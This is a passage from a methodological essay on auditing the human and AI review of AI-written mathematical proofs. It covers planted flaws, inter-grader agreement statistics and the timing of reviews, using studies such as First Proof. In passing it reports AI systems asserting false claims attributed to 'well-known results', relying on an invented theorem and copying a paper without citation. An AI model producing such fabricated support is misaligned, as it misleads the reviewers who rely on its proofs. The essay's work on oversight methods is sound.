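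*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its planted errors from subtle to blatant. The strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, while the weakest found fewer than 5% even of the blatant ones. Grading planted flaws would be useful in mathematics too, because reviewers who are slowly getting worse will probably begin to miss the subtle flaws while still catching the obvious ones. An overall average could hide that change for several rounds of testing.

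### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many natural flaws reviewers have missed. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed the method for software in the early 1970s. A programmer plants known bugs in a program, and testers look for bugs without knowing which ones are planted. The share of planted bugs they find is used to estimate the share of real bugs they find.

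For mathematics, the organizer would add 20 proofs with planted flaws to a batch of new AI proofs whose status nobody knows. Suppose reviewers find 15 of the 20 planted flaws and also find 9 natural ones. They have found 75% of the planted flaws, so if natural flaws are equally easy to find,

natural flaws in the batch ≈ 9 × 20 / 15 = 12.

About three natural flaws therefore remain unfound. If the batch contained 100 new proofs, each with at most one flaw, and reviewers rejected only the nine in which they found flaws, about 3 of the 91 accepted proofs would be flawed, an accepted-error share of 3.3%. The audit can estimate this share, which cannot be determined from the record of accepted proofs alone.

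The estimate is rough, however. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is 51% to 91%. That range alone puts the number of natural flaws between 10 and 18. False alarms can also inflate the estimate. If a second expert overturned two of the nine reported natural flaws, the estimate would fall from 12 to about 9.

The assumption that reviewers find natural flaws as easily as planted ones is more worrying. If they found natural flaws only half as often as planted ones, the batch would contain 24 natural flaws, and 15 would still be unfound. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on published AI papers. Researchers confirmed 263 of the mistakes it flagged in 60 papers, and in a separate test the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. From these figures, Mills's formula would give a total of about 440 mistakes in the papers. But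 the checker found 67% of planted mathematical mistakes and only 54% of planted cross-reference mistakes. Applying the first rate to all mistakes gives a total of about 390, and applying the second gives about 490. Comparing what two independent reviewers find also gives an estimate without planting flaws, but it relies on other assumptions.

### How many reviews an audit needs

Small audits can easily miss a serious decline. Suppose the miss rate rises from 20% to 35% between two rounds. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise (a power of 80%) with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the organizer needs about 138 independent reviews of flawed proofs in each round. The standard formula is

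n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ = 0.20, p₂ = 0.35 and p̄ is their average, 0.275. With only 30 flawed-proof reviews per round, the organizer would detect the rise about one time in four. A larger change is easier to see, and 39 reviews per round would be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 50%.

A perfect score in a small audit is also weak evidence that reviewers rarely miss flaws. Reviewers who miss 10% of flaws would still catch all of 30 planted flaws about 4% of the time, so 30 reviews without a miss can't rule out a miss rate close to 10%. Ruling out a rate of 2% would take about 150 reviews without a miss.

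The reviews have to be independent, and often they won't be. If five reviewers read the same altered proof and its flaw is easy to find, all five may find it. With five reviewers per proof and a correlation of 0.2 between their verdicts, the organizer would need 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many reviews, or about 250. The organizer would use the same hours better by altering more proofs and assigning fewer reviewers to each.

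One round of the full audit would take 6,900 expert hours, close to four years of full-time work for one person. This assumes 25 hours per review and 276 reviews, 138 of flawed proofs and 138 of sound ones. For comparison, the second round of First Proof had 30 referees and needed at least 78 reports, on solutions of at most 12 pages. A single journal could hardly run the full audit, but several journals and institutes could share one.

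Comparing a single round with a fixed threshold, such as a 20% miss rate, may be enough for a warning. This takes fewer reviews than comparing it with an earlier round, which has its own sampling error. About 63 reviews of flawed proofs would give an 80% chance of detecting a true miss rate of 35%. An organizer who checks after every few reviews needs a different calculation, because repeated checks create more chances for a false alarm.

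Later rounds can also look better simply because weaker reviewers have left. In the first review of the BMJ trial, reviewers who completed no others found an average of 2.11 major errors, while those who continued found 2.67. Comparing the same people in both rounds avoids this problem.

### When flaws are rare

An audit in which half the proofs are flawed is efficient, but it may make reviewers more suspicious than they are in ordinary work. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an image-search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, observers' miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when targets were rarer. If the observers stayed just as perceptive and only became less willing to report a target, their threshold for reporting one rose by about 0.95 standard deviations.

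Suppose the same shift happened to mathematicians who miss 10% of flaws and reject 5% of sound proofs in an audit where half the proofs are flawed. When flaws are rare, they would miss 37% of them and reject only 0.5% of sound proofs. The audit would understate their everyday miss rate by nearly a factor of four. Nobody knows whether the effect is this large for proofs, where a reader works through an argument for days instead of glancing at an image. But it would matter in the situation Kontorovich worries about, where a system's papers are nearly always correct.

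An organizer could imitate that situation by making 1% of the proofs flawed, but getting 138 reviews of flawed proofs would then take 13,800 reviews. Even at 10%, it would take 1,380. It would be more practical to slip a few altered proofs into ordinary refereeing at several journals over a year, with the reviewers' general consent. The reviewers would be doing that work anyway, and flawed proofs would stay rare. The organizer could also compare a small stream of proofs that are rarely flawed with an audit in which half are flawed, to learn how much the share of flawed proofs affects reviewers' performance.

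The organizer should keep the mix of flawed and sound proofs the same in every round, and should tell reviewers the same thing about it each time. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that was told the true error rate checked more of a draft as the rate rose. Human reviewers who hear that half the proofs are flawed could well do the same. If one round announced the share of flawed proofs and the next did not, a change in the miss rate might reflect only the announcement.

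### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The main objection to seeded audits is that a planted flaw is an edit to a working proof, whereas an AI system writes the rest of its proof around its own mistake. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one wrong intermediate claim, the rest of a proof can be locally valid and the error invisible on the surface. An edited step might fit its surroundings less well, which would make planted flaws easier to find. But planted flaws could also be harder to find, because AI systems often go wrong at the hardest step, where a good referee looks first, while someone planting a flaw might choose a step that nobody would think to question.

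Two studies in medicine give a hint that natural errors are harder to catch than planted ones. The BMJ reviewers found about a third of the major errors planted in their test papers. In another study, 260 readers missed 95% of 39 discrepancies already in a published clinical trial report, according to NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*. But the comparison is weak, because discrepancies are statements that contradict each other, and many may be trivial.

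An organizer who uses only natural flaws is limited to those somebody has already found. Barkallah and colleagues assembled 100 arXiv papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later disclosed, and 16 AI proofs from First Proof, 13 of them flawed. They kept only the AI proofs on which the referees agreed. This is sensible for getting reliable labels, but it probably removes flaws that some referees overlooked, and any flaw that every referee missed is absent too. Those flaws matter most for measuring a miss rate. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the organizer knows about them whether or not any reviewer finds them.

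Natural flaws are also harder to label. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested AI checkers on computer-generated proofs with injected errors and AI-written proofs with natural errors. Some of the AI-written proofs broke the rules of the test but were arguably correct in spirit. A reviewer who accepted one might fairly object to having that counted as a miss.

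A defender of planted flaws can also argue that the trend in the miss rate matters more than its level. If planted flaws are always somewhat too easy, the audit will understate the miss rate in every round but still show it rising.

That reply is only partly convincing, because the mistakes AI systems make change over time. If new models stop making the errors in last year's catalogue and start making subtler ones, reviewers could keep catching the planted flaws while missing more and more of the natural ones.

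The organizer can check whether the planted flaws have gone out of date by including some known natural flaws from recent AI proofs in every round. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of the planted flaws and 30% of the natural ones in the first round. If they miss 20% and 45% a year later, the planted flaws are out of date and the organizer needs a new catalogue. The anchor set should stay the same so that rounds can still be compared after the catalogue changes.

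Until such a comparison exists, a bad result deserves more weight than a good one, because missing obvious planted flaws is a problem whatever natural flaws look like, while reviewers who catch every planted flaw may still be missing others.

### Consent and keeping flawed copies contained

An audit asks experts to spend days on a deliberately broken proof. Doing this without their agreement would waste their time and could make them lose trust in the organizer. Secrecy might also be unnecessary. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, one of the five groups did not know it was taking part in a study, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many weaknesses they found. But only about half the reviewers replied, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

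Schroter and colleagues told their reviewers which papers belonged to the study. They acknowledged that this could have made reviewers careless, because the task was artificial, or unusually careful, because they were being watched. A reasonable compromise is to ask reviewers to agree in advance that some of the proofs they receive over the coming year may contain planted flaws, without telling them which. The agreement should promise that nobody will use the results to rank individual reviewers, since experts who fear embarrassment may decline to take part, and those who remain may not be typical.

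Reviewers may recognize an altered proof. Some of the BMJ reviewers searched the literature and found that their papers came from published articles. Some then assumed that the papers must be good, while others realized that someone had corrupted them and looked harder for errors. A mathematician who finds the original of an AI proof online can just compare the two versions. Forbidding literature searches would prevent this, but would also stop reviewers from checking citations. It is better to plant flaws in sound proofs that their owners have not yet released.

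Flawed copies must also stay out of the literature. The organizer should number every copy, sound or altered, keep a private list of the altered ones, and ask reviewers not to share or cite anything from the audit. Copies could also leak through AI tools. When First Proof's contributors tested their unpublished problems on AI models, they used services that agreed to retain no data, and reviewers who consult an AI checker during an audit should use such services too.

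Debriefing keeps reviewers from relying on a false lemma they read in the audit, but a reviewer who knows where the flaw is can't be tested on that proof again. The organizer can debrief reviewers on new proofs immediately and on anchor proofs only after retiring them. Reviewers would have to agree to the delay beforehand, and the anchor set should leave out results they are likely to use in their own work.

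## Measuring disagreement between graders

Planted flaws take time to prepare, and they may not resemble the mistakes AI systems make. It takes less work to have two experts grade each new proof without consulting each other, and to record how often their verdicts match. If AI proofs are becoming too subtle for their readers, one expert will catch flaws that the other misses, and agreement should fall. But two experts also agree when they both miss a flaw, so agreement can be high even when review is failing badly.

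### Collecting independent verdicts

Each grader should read the same version of the proof, with the same time limit and tools, and submit a written verdict before talking to any other grader. The organizer should also hide which AI system wrote the proof. Schmitt and colleagues label the AI answers to each question "A", "B", "C" and so on, shuffle the labels differently for each grader, and reveal the systems only after the grader finishes that question.

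Organizers can measure disagreement between graders by giving only some of the proofs to a second grader. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked 5,062 AI proofs as correct or incorrect, and about 10% of the proofs went to a second judge. Organizers should choose the proofs for the second grader at random, because choosing the ones that look doubtful would make graders seem to disagree more than they usually do.

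Unfinished reviews can distort agreement just as they distort the miss rate. Suppose two graders judge 100 proofs and disagree on 10. In the next round they give up on the 20 hardest proofs and disagree on 4 of the other 80. Their agreement rises from 90% to 95% because they stopped judging the proofs they used to disagree about.

Shared tools can make graders agree for the wrong reason. Partway through their project, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing judges an AI-written list of possible problems in each proof, without a verdict. The judges reported that the lists made them faster and more accurate. The researchers checked whether the judges had started copying the model that wrote the lists, and found no significant change in how often the judges' verdicts matched the model's. But this check didn't measure agreement between judges. Two people who read the same list may notice the same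 errors and overlook the same ones, so the organizer should keep the tools unchanged between rounds.

Finally, the organizer should save the original verdicts even if somebody later settles the disagreements. *QEDBENCH* recruited 48 experts, matched them to problems in the fields they publish in, and gave each problem to two of them whenever possible. If the two disagreed, a third expert decided. This is a good way to get one reliable score per proof, but the final score doesn't show whether the first two experts agreed.

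### Correcting for chance

The share of matching verdicts, called raw agreement, can be high even if the graders are guessing. If each accepts 90% of proofs at random, they will both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance from how often each grader accepts:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

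A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The same raw agreement can give very different kappas.

| Per 100 proofs | Each grader accepts 50 | Each grader accepts 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 85 |
| Both reject | 45 | 5 |
| Graders split | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Two graders can agree on 90% of proofs and still often disagree about which ones are flawed. If each accepts half the proofs, then when one rejects a proof, the other has a 90% chance of rejecting it too. If each accepts 90%, that chance is only 50%.

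Kappa can also identify graders who accept the right number of proofs but the wrong ones. In *QEDBENCH*, human experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the seven AI judges, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that rate, passing 72.2%. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the humans had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. These figures imply a raw agreement of about 79% and a kappa of about 0.50. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate was further from the humans', at 74.1%, but its kappa works out higher, at about 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs. It agreed with the humans about 74% of the time, compared with 67.7% for a judge that passed every proof, and its kappa is about 0.28. All of these models are now old, but the same calculation works for human graders.

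Kappa can fall even when the graders haven't changed. Suppose two graders independently miss 10% of flawed proofs and reject 5% of sound ones. If half the proofs are flawed, their kappa is 0.72. If 10% are flawed, it is 0.56, and if 1% are flawed, it is 0.13, although their raw agreement rises slightly, from 86% to 90%. If an AI system improves and produces fewer flawed proofs, the drop in kappa could therefore look like a collapse in reviewing. An organizer should report raw agreement, kappa and the acceptance rate together, and compute kappa separately on the anchor set, where the mix of flawed and sound proofs stays the same.

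### Several verdicts or several graders

Many studies use more than two verdicts. Weighted kappa then treats some disagreements as worse than others:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed disagreement) / (average disagreement expected by chance).

Suppose two graders sort 100 proofs into four verdicts: flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. Each uses every verdict 25 times. They agree exactly on 60 proofs and are one step apart on the other 40. Ordinary kappa is 0.47. Weighted kappa is 0.68 if each disagreement is weighted by the number of steps between the verdicts, and 0.84 if it is weighted by the square of that number, which penalizes big gaps more heavily. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the weights are reported with it.

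Both sets of weights also treat every one-step disagreement alike. If the 40 splits are all between "flawless" and "minor revisions" or between "major revisions" and "reject", the graders never disagree about whether a proof passes. If the splits are all between "minor revisions" and "major revisions", the graders disagree about whether 40% of the proofs pass, and their kappa for passing or failing is 0.20. Weighted kappa is the same in both cases. To measure whether reviewers can still find fatal flaws, the organizer should first reduce the verdicts to pass or fail.

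Krippendorff's alpha handles panels of different sizes, such as two graders for some proofs and three for others. It has the same form as weighted kappa, but pools the verdicts of all the graders. Suppose three graders judge each of five proofs. They all accept two, all reject two and split two to one in favour of accepting the fifth. Two graders judge each of another five proofs, and they both accept two, both reject two and split on one. That makes 25 verdicts, 13 of them acceptances. Pick one at random, then pick another grader's verdict on the same proof, and the two will differ 16% of the time. Pick any two of the 25 verdicts at random and they will differ 52% of the time. So

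alpha = 1 − 0.16 / 0.52 = 0.69.

Counting unanimous panels would be misleading here because a larger panel has more chances to split. Two independent graders who each miss 10% of flawed proofs agree on 82% of them, but three such graders are unanimous on only 73%.

### How often graders agree

Schmitt and colleagues had several people independently grade AI answers to 43 research-level questions, which produced 144 pairwise comparisons. The graders scored each answer from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution. They gave the same score in 56.2% of comparisons and came within one point in 89.6%. The second figure, which the main text rounds to 90% and calls high, is less impressive than it sounds because two people choosing scores at random would come within one point 62.5% of the time. A 2 and a 3 also count as agreement, even though one grader thinks the proof is incomplete and the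 other thinks it is finished.

The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but less often on what was wrong: 74.4% on whether the AI system had invented facts, 70.4% on calculation errors and 66.7% on incorrect logic. That last figure may be barely better than chance. If each grader reported incorrect logic in 40% of answers, kappa would be about 0.31, and if each reported it in 20%, kappa would be slightly below zero. This is worrying because incorrect logic is the category closest to a fatal flaw in a proof. The graders disagreed partly because the second set of graders knew the subjects less well than the people who wrote the questions.

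Dekoninck and colleagues found much higher agreement on easier mathematics. Their judges were former International Mathematical Olympiad contestants or people who had nearly qualified, and about 84% of the problems were at high school level. Two judges marking the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. If the proofs with two judges were typical of the full set, in which 43% were correct, the kappa would be about 0.80. Four experienced judges had first marked about 300 proofs, with about 35% going to two of them, and the team rewrote the instructions wherever the judges had understood them differently. A coordinator then continued to review disagreements. Most of the remaining ones arose because a judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not prevent.

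*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on graph theory, including 11 graduate-level proof problems. Three experienced graders of graduate mathematics scored every answer to those 11 problems as 0, 0.5 or 1, and then each converted their own scores to "correct" or "incorrect". Kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83, though with so few problems, some of that spread could be luck. The graders disagreed even though all three had a reference solution, which referees of new results do not have. Converting the scores to two verdicts may also have added disagreement, since one grader could call a half-correct proof "correct" while another called it "incorrect".

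These studies suggest that experts agree well on short proofs with clear standards and less well at research level. They don't establish that agreement has declined over time, because each used different graders, problems and scales. The standard for passing also varies. *QEDBENCH* gives 0.9 to a proof that fails to explain a small point and 0.75 to one with a small, isolated logical error, and only the first passes. The research-level test First Proof passes a proof with a few errors if a specialist can readily correct them.

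### First Proof's second batch

Mathematicians discussed the correctness of AI solutions to First Proof's first batch, in February 2026, informally. For the second batch, in June, Abouzaid and colleagues organized formal refereeing. They ran four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems and got 39 solutions, since a technical failure kept one system from answering one problem. They recruited three referees for each problem, 30 in all, and assigned two or three to each solution depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June and judged the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The editors then read the reports and issued a single verdict on each solution.

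| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that may not be salvageable | 19 |

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to call revisions minor if they would trust a specialist to fix the error without anybody reviewing the correction. This is essentially the line between a repairable flaw and a fatal one. By this standard, 17 solutions passed and 22 had a fatal flaw or didn't solve the problem.

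The editors describe two disagreements between referees. In one, about a solution to a problem in computability theory, one referee asked for minor revisions and another called the solution essentially flawless. Both thought the mathematics was correct. The second referee had noticed a misleading overview in the middle of the proof, but nothing in the argument relied on it.

The other split was over a solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of linear independence. The solution cited two sources for a claim it relied on, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and either verdict means that the proof failed.

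The editors' summaries report matching recommendations on 22 solutions. For another 15, they describe the referees' criticisms but don't give every recommendation. Exact agreement was therefore between 56% (22 of 39) and 95% (37 of 39). For all 24 solutions with clearly reported recommendations, the referees agreed on whether the proof passed. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Referees who split on 12% of proofs would still agree on all 24 about one time in twenty. First Proof published the individual reports, so an organizer could use them to calculate alpha for all 39.

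The referees were also not fully independent. They had to make their own judgments, but they could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification, and even asking why a lemma holds can alert a colleague to a gap.

Many of the failures were also easy to spot. Of the 19 rejected solutions, five were openly incomplete and two were attempts to prove a false statement. Another relied on an invented theorem that was equivalent to the problem and was attributed to an earlier paper by the person who had set it, which all three referees noticed. Agreement on solutions like these is weak evidence that referees would agree on subtle flaws.

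ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to one problem was a better test. The problem was to determine whether an equation for heat flow with random noise has at most one invariant measure, meaning a probability distribution that stays the same over time. ChatGPT claimed a complete proof, and it correctly showed that such a distribution exists, which is the easier part. Its uniqueness proof needed a property called absolute continuity to hold at every starting point, but it cited a theorem that guarantees this only at almost every point. ChatGPT had even identified this as the key step. All three referees recommended rejection, but the editors remarked that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

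Two mathematicians from a neighbouring field might both have accepted that solution, and so agreed perfectly. An organizer could get an early warning by pairing a specialist with a near-specialist on some proofs and two specialists on others. If agreement falls in the mixed pairs but not between specialists, the flaws may be becoming too hard for anyone but specialists to catch. First Proof planned a third batch for August to October 2026 with a similar process, and organizers could start by comparing the reports from that batch with those from June.

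### Truth, severity and style

Disagreement is a warning sign only if it is about whether the proof works. First Proof's rules removed much of the disagreement about anything else. The editors told referees that a comprehensible and correct solution should get nothing worse than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. One solution in discrete geometry copied parts of a published paper almost line by line, down to the labels, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for that, but the solution passed because the mathematics was right.

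The referees still disagreed about style. One called a lattice theory proof "quite difficult to check line-by-line", while another found it routine to check. All three considered it correct. If the editors had asked for a single score covering correctness and clarity, this would have looked like a disagreement about whether the proof was correct.

To tell these cases apart, the organizer can have the graders exchange reports after both have submitted their verdicts, then ask each grader about every flaw either one reported.

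| What the graders say after exchanging reports | Type of disagreement |
|---|---|
| One grader had missed the flaw and now accepts that it is fatal | Missed flaw |
| Both examined the step, and one still thinks it is valid | Truth |
| Both see an error but disagree about whether a repair needs review | Severity |
| Both think the proof is sound but disagree about the writing or citations | Style |

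A rise in missed flaws is the clearest sign of trouble, because it shows that a competent reader can overlook them. When graders disagree about whether a flaw is real, a third expert is needed, because the grader who rejected the proof may be wrong. If they disagree only about how serious the flaw is, they need clearer rules, such as First Proof's test of whether a correction would need review.

The exchange must not change the original verdicts, and the organizer should interpret its outcome cautiously, because a grader who gives way may have been persuaded by a colleague's confidence or seniority rather than by the mathematics.

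### Agreement falls and then recovers

Suppose two graders each miss a share *m* of fatally flawed proofs, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on a flawed proof if both miss the flaw, which happens with probability *m*², or if both catch it, which happens with probability (1 − *m*)². Their agreement on flawed proofs is therefore

*m*² + (1 − *m*)².

Two graders who miss flaws independently agree on 82% of flawed proofs if each misses 10% of the flaws. Agreement falls to 50% if each misses half, and returns to 82% if each misses 90%. The next table also covers a batch where 30% of the proofs are flawed and each grader rejects 5% of the sound ones.

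| Miss rate of each grader | Agreement on flawed proofs | Flawed proofs that both accept | Agreement on the whole batch | Kappa for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1% | 88% | 0.72 |
| 30% | 58% | 9% | 81% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 78% | 0.28 |
| 70% | 58% | 49% | 81% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 82% | 81% | 88% | 0.01 |

Disagreement between graders works best as an early warning while they still catch most flaws. If their miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%, their disagreement on flawed proofs rises from 9.5% to 18%, almost twice as many percentage points. Once the miss rate passes 50%, disagreement falls as the graders get worse, so their reviewing can appear to be improving.

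The Open Proof Corpus contains a real example of the ambiguity. Dekoninck and colleagues assumed that their judges made independent mistakes at a common rate *p*, solved 0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*², and reported an error rate of 5%. But 95% also solves the equation. The sensible choice is 5% because nobody would believe that former olympiad contestants misjudge 95% of mostly high school proofs, but that reasoning relies on what we know about the judges, not on their agreement. The larger answer would be much harder to rule out for a 300-page proof in a field with six specialists.

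The reported 5% error rate is also based on the assumption that judges are as likely to reject a sound proof as to accept a flawed one. Since most disagreements came from overlooked errors, it may be closer to the truth to assume that every mistake was a missed flaw. In that case, if 57% of the proofs were flawed, the judges missed about 9% of the flawed proofs, nearly twice the reported rate.

An organizer doesn't know which new proofs are flawed, so can measure agreement only on the whole batch. In the table, that agreement drops by at most ten points. If only 10% of the proofs were flawed, it would go from 90% to 86% and back. Detecting a fall that small with 80% power would take about 1,600 proofs per round, with two graders for each proof. The organizer could also miss the dip entirely, because if a new model raises the miss rate from 10% to 90% between two annual rounds, agreement will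 be the same in both.

A low kappa with a high acceptance rate could mean that the AI system has become excellent or that graders have stopped noticing its mistakes. Kappa keeps falling as graders come to miss nearly every flaw, because their few rejections are mostly false alarms, which rarely land on the same proof. But it also fell to 0.13 in the earlier example of good graders who rarely saw a flawed proof.

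All of this assumes that graders make independent mistakes, which is optimistic. Some flaws are hard for everybody, and mathematicians in the same field learn the same habits and trust the same theorems. If the correlation between the graders' misses is ρ, their agreement on flawed proofs becomes

1 − 2*m*(1 − *m*)(1 − ρ).

If two graders each miss 50% of flaws, they agree on 50% of flaws when their misses are independent, 60% when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.2, and 90% when ρ is 0.8. If graders always missed the same flaws, they would never disagree, so their agreement rate would give no warning however many they missed.

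AI proofs may make this kind of shared mistake more likely. Schmitt and colleagues found that AI systems often make just one false claim, state it confidently and attribute it to a "well-known result". Two busy experts could easily let the same claim pass. Different systems also sometimes took the same wrong shortcut, so a referee who asks a second system to check the first one's proof could get a false impression of consensus.

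Two graders' reports can also help estimate how many flawed proofs both graders missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals by catching, marking and recatching them. Suppose the first grader finds fatal flaws in 20 proofs, the second finds them in 18, and 12 proofs are on both lists. The second grader found 12 of the first grader's 20, or 60%. If the second grader also found 60% of all the flawed proofs, the batch contains 18 / 0.6 = 30 of them. Together the graders found 26, so they missed about 4.

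This requires the graders to be independent, but it doesn't require planted flaws. If the batch also contained ten flawed proofs that neither grader could have caught, both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 4. No statistic based only on the graders' verdicts can count flaws that none of them can detect.

The organizer therefore needs some proofs already known to be valid or flawed. Adding a few proofs with planted flaws to the batch that two experts grade would take little extra effort. If agreement recovers after a dip and both graders reject the planted proofs, the recovery may be real. If both accept them, the graders agree because they are making the same mistakes.

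## Measuring how long verification takes

An organizer can time any review, even when only one person reads the proof and nobody yet knows whether it is flawed. If AI proofs are becoming harder to check, careful reviewers should start taking longer to reach a verdict before they start missing many flaws. But review times can mislead, because reviewers who give up tend to be left out of the record and those who stop reading carefully finish sooner.

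### What to log

| Entry | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Hours to verdict | Working hours spent on the proof, with time spent writing the report listed separately |
| Hours to first flaw | Working hours until the reviewer found a flaw that they still considered fatal at the end |
| Pages | Length of the proof, and how many pages the reviewer worked through |
| Questions asked | Each question to an author, colleague or AI tool, and what it was about |
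| Abandoned reviews | Hours spent before stopping, and the reason for stopping |

Calendar time is a poor substitute for working hours, because a proof can sit with a referee for six months and get only ten hours of attention. Reviewers should log their hours as they work, since few people can recall them accurately months later.

The organizer should report times for acceptances and rejections separately, because a reviewer has to read a whole proof to accept it but may need only a page to reject it. Abouzaid and colleagues describe an AI solution in metric geometry with two false inequalities on its first page. A referee refuted both by enlarging the two rectangles in the problem by a factor c, which multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. If AI systems began to produce more proofs with such obvious early errors, the average review would get shorter even though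 the reviewers hadn't changed.

Detecting a change in review time takes fewer reviews than detecting a change in the miss rate. Review times vary a lot, so it is better to compare their logarithms. Suppose about two-thirds of reviews take between 1/2.2 and 2.2 times the typical number of hours, which is a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale. Then 61 completed reviews per round give an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in the typical time, and 21 give the same chance of detecting a doubling. These can be ordinary reviews, whereas detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 35% took 138 reviews per round, all of proofs already known to be flawed.

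### Reviews that end without a verdict

Suppose ten reviewers each read a proof. Six reach a verdict, after 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 hours. The other four give up after 13, 18, 25 and 30 hours. The completed reviews took 11.7 hours on average, but this leaves out the reviewers who struggled most. Counting the abandoned reviews as finished raises the average to 15.6 hours, which is still too low because those four reviewers would have needed more time than they spent.

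Statisticians call the abandoned reviews censored. The organizer knows that one of them would have taken more than 13 hours, but not how much more. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends and some patients are still alive, and they developed survival analysis to deal with it. The usual tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, goes through the verdicts in order of time:

share still undecided after a verdict = share undecided before it × (1 − 1 / number of reviewers still working).

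In the example, four of the ten reviewers have finished by 12 hours, so 60% are undecided. One gives up at 13 hours, leaving five, and one of those five finishes at 15 hours. The undecided share falls to 60% × 4/5 = 48%. Another reviewer gives up at 18 hours, leaving three, and one of those three finishes at 20 hours, which lowers the share to 48% × 2/3 = 32%. The estimated median is 15 hours, when the undecided share first falls below half, compared with 11 hours for the completed reviews alone.

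Leaving out abandoned reviews can make reviewers look faster when they are only giving up sooner. Suppose the next year's reviewers work at the same speed, but anyone without a verdict gives up at 12 hours. Only the reviews of 5, 8, 10 and 12 hours are completed, so the average time for completed reviews falls from 11.7 hours to 8.75. The Kaplan–Meier curve is the same in both years up to 12 hours, which correctly shows that reviewers got no faster.

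The method assumes that reviewers who give up would have needed about as long as those who carry on. That is reasonable if they stopped because term started, but not if they were stuck. In the first year of the example, an estimated 68% of reviewers would reach a verdict within 20 hours. If the four who gave up would never have finished, the true figure is 60%. The organizer can report both figures, and the reviewers' reasons for stopping help to show which is closer.

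Referees spent four years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which combined hundreds of pages of text with long computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, told Hales that they had not been able to certify the proof and would not be able to, because they had run out of energy. They were "99% sure" of it, and the journal published the paper in 2005 anyway. This is a famous example of a censored review, because the referees stopped before finishing. A full check would have taken them more than four years, though nobody knows how much more, so it would be wrong to record the case as a four-year review that ended in acceptance.

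### How quickly reviewers find flaws

Suppose a proof has one fatal flaw, and a reviewer who hasn't found it yet is equally likely to find it in any hour of reading. If λ is the rate of discovery per hour, the probability that the reviewer has found the flaw after t hours is

P(found by t) = 1 − exp(−λt).

With λ = 0.5, six hours of checking finds 95% of flaws. If the next model's flaws are subtler and λ falls to 0.1, six hours finds only 45%, and finding 95% takes 30 hours. The average time to find a flaw rises from 1/0.5 = 2 hours to 1/0.1 = 10 hours.

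This slowdown can come well before the miss rate becomes unacceptable. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the detection threshold is a 10% miss rate for reviewers with 25 hours. If reviewers accept every proof in which they find no flaw, their miss rate is exp(−25λ). When λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, each search takes five times as long, but the miss rate rises from almost zero to only 8%, which is still below the threshold. If λ then halves to 0.05, the miss rate rises to 29%. Reviewers with only six hours would get no such warning, because the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise their miss rate from 5% to 55%.

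To estimate λ, the organizer divides the number of times reviewers found the flaw by the total hours they spent looking, including the hours of those who found nothing. Suppose 20 reviewers each spend up to six hours on a proof with a planted flaw. Nine find it, after 2.7 hours on average, and eleven use all six hours without finding it. Together they spend about 90 hours, so λ is about 9/90 = 0.1. Using only the nine successes would give 1/2.7 = 0.37, almost four times too high. When λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the average time of reviewers who succeed within six hours rises only from 1.7 hours to 2.7, because most of the slowdown is in the searches that fail.

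Using one constant λ for all flaws is a simplification, because some are much easier to find than others. Suppose half the flaws have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 0.02. Reviewers will find 53% of them in six hours. An organizer who fitted a single rate to that result would predict that finding 95% would take 24 hours, but it would actually take about 115, because most of the flaws left after six hours are the hard ones. If a flaw depends on a theory the reviewer has never learned, its λ may be practically zero, and extra hours won't help. Organizers should therefore plot the share of flaws found against time and see where the curve flattens, rather than extrapolate from the first few hours.

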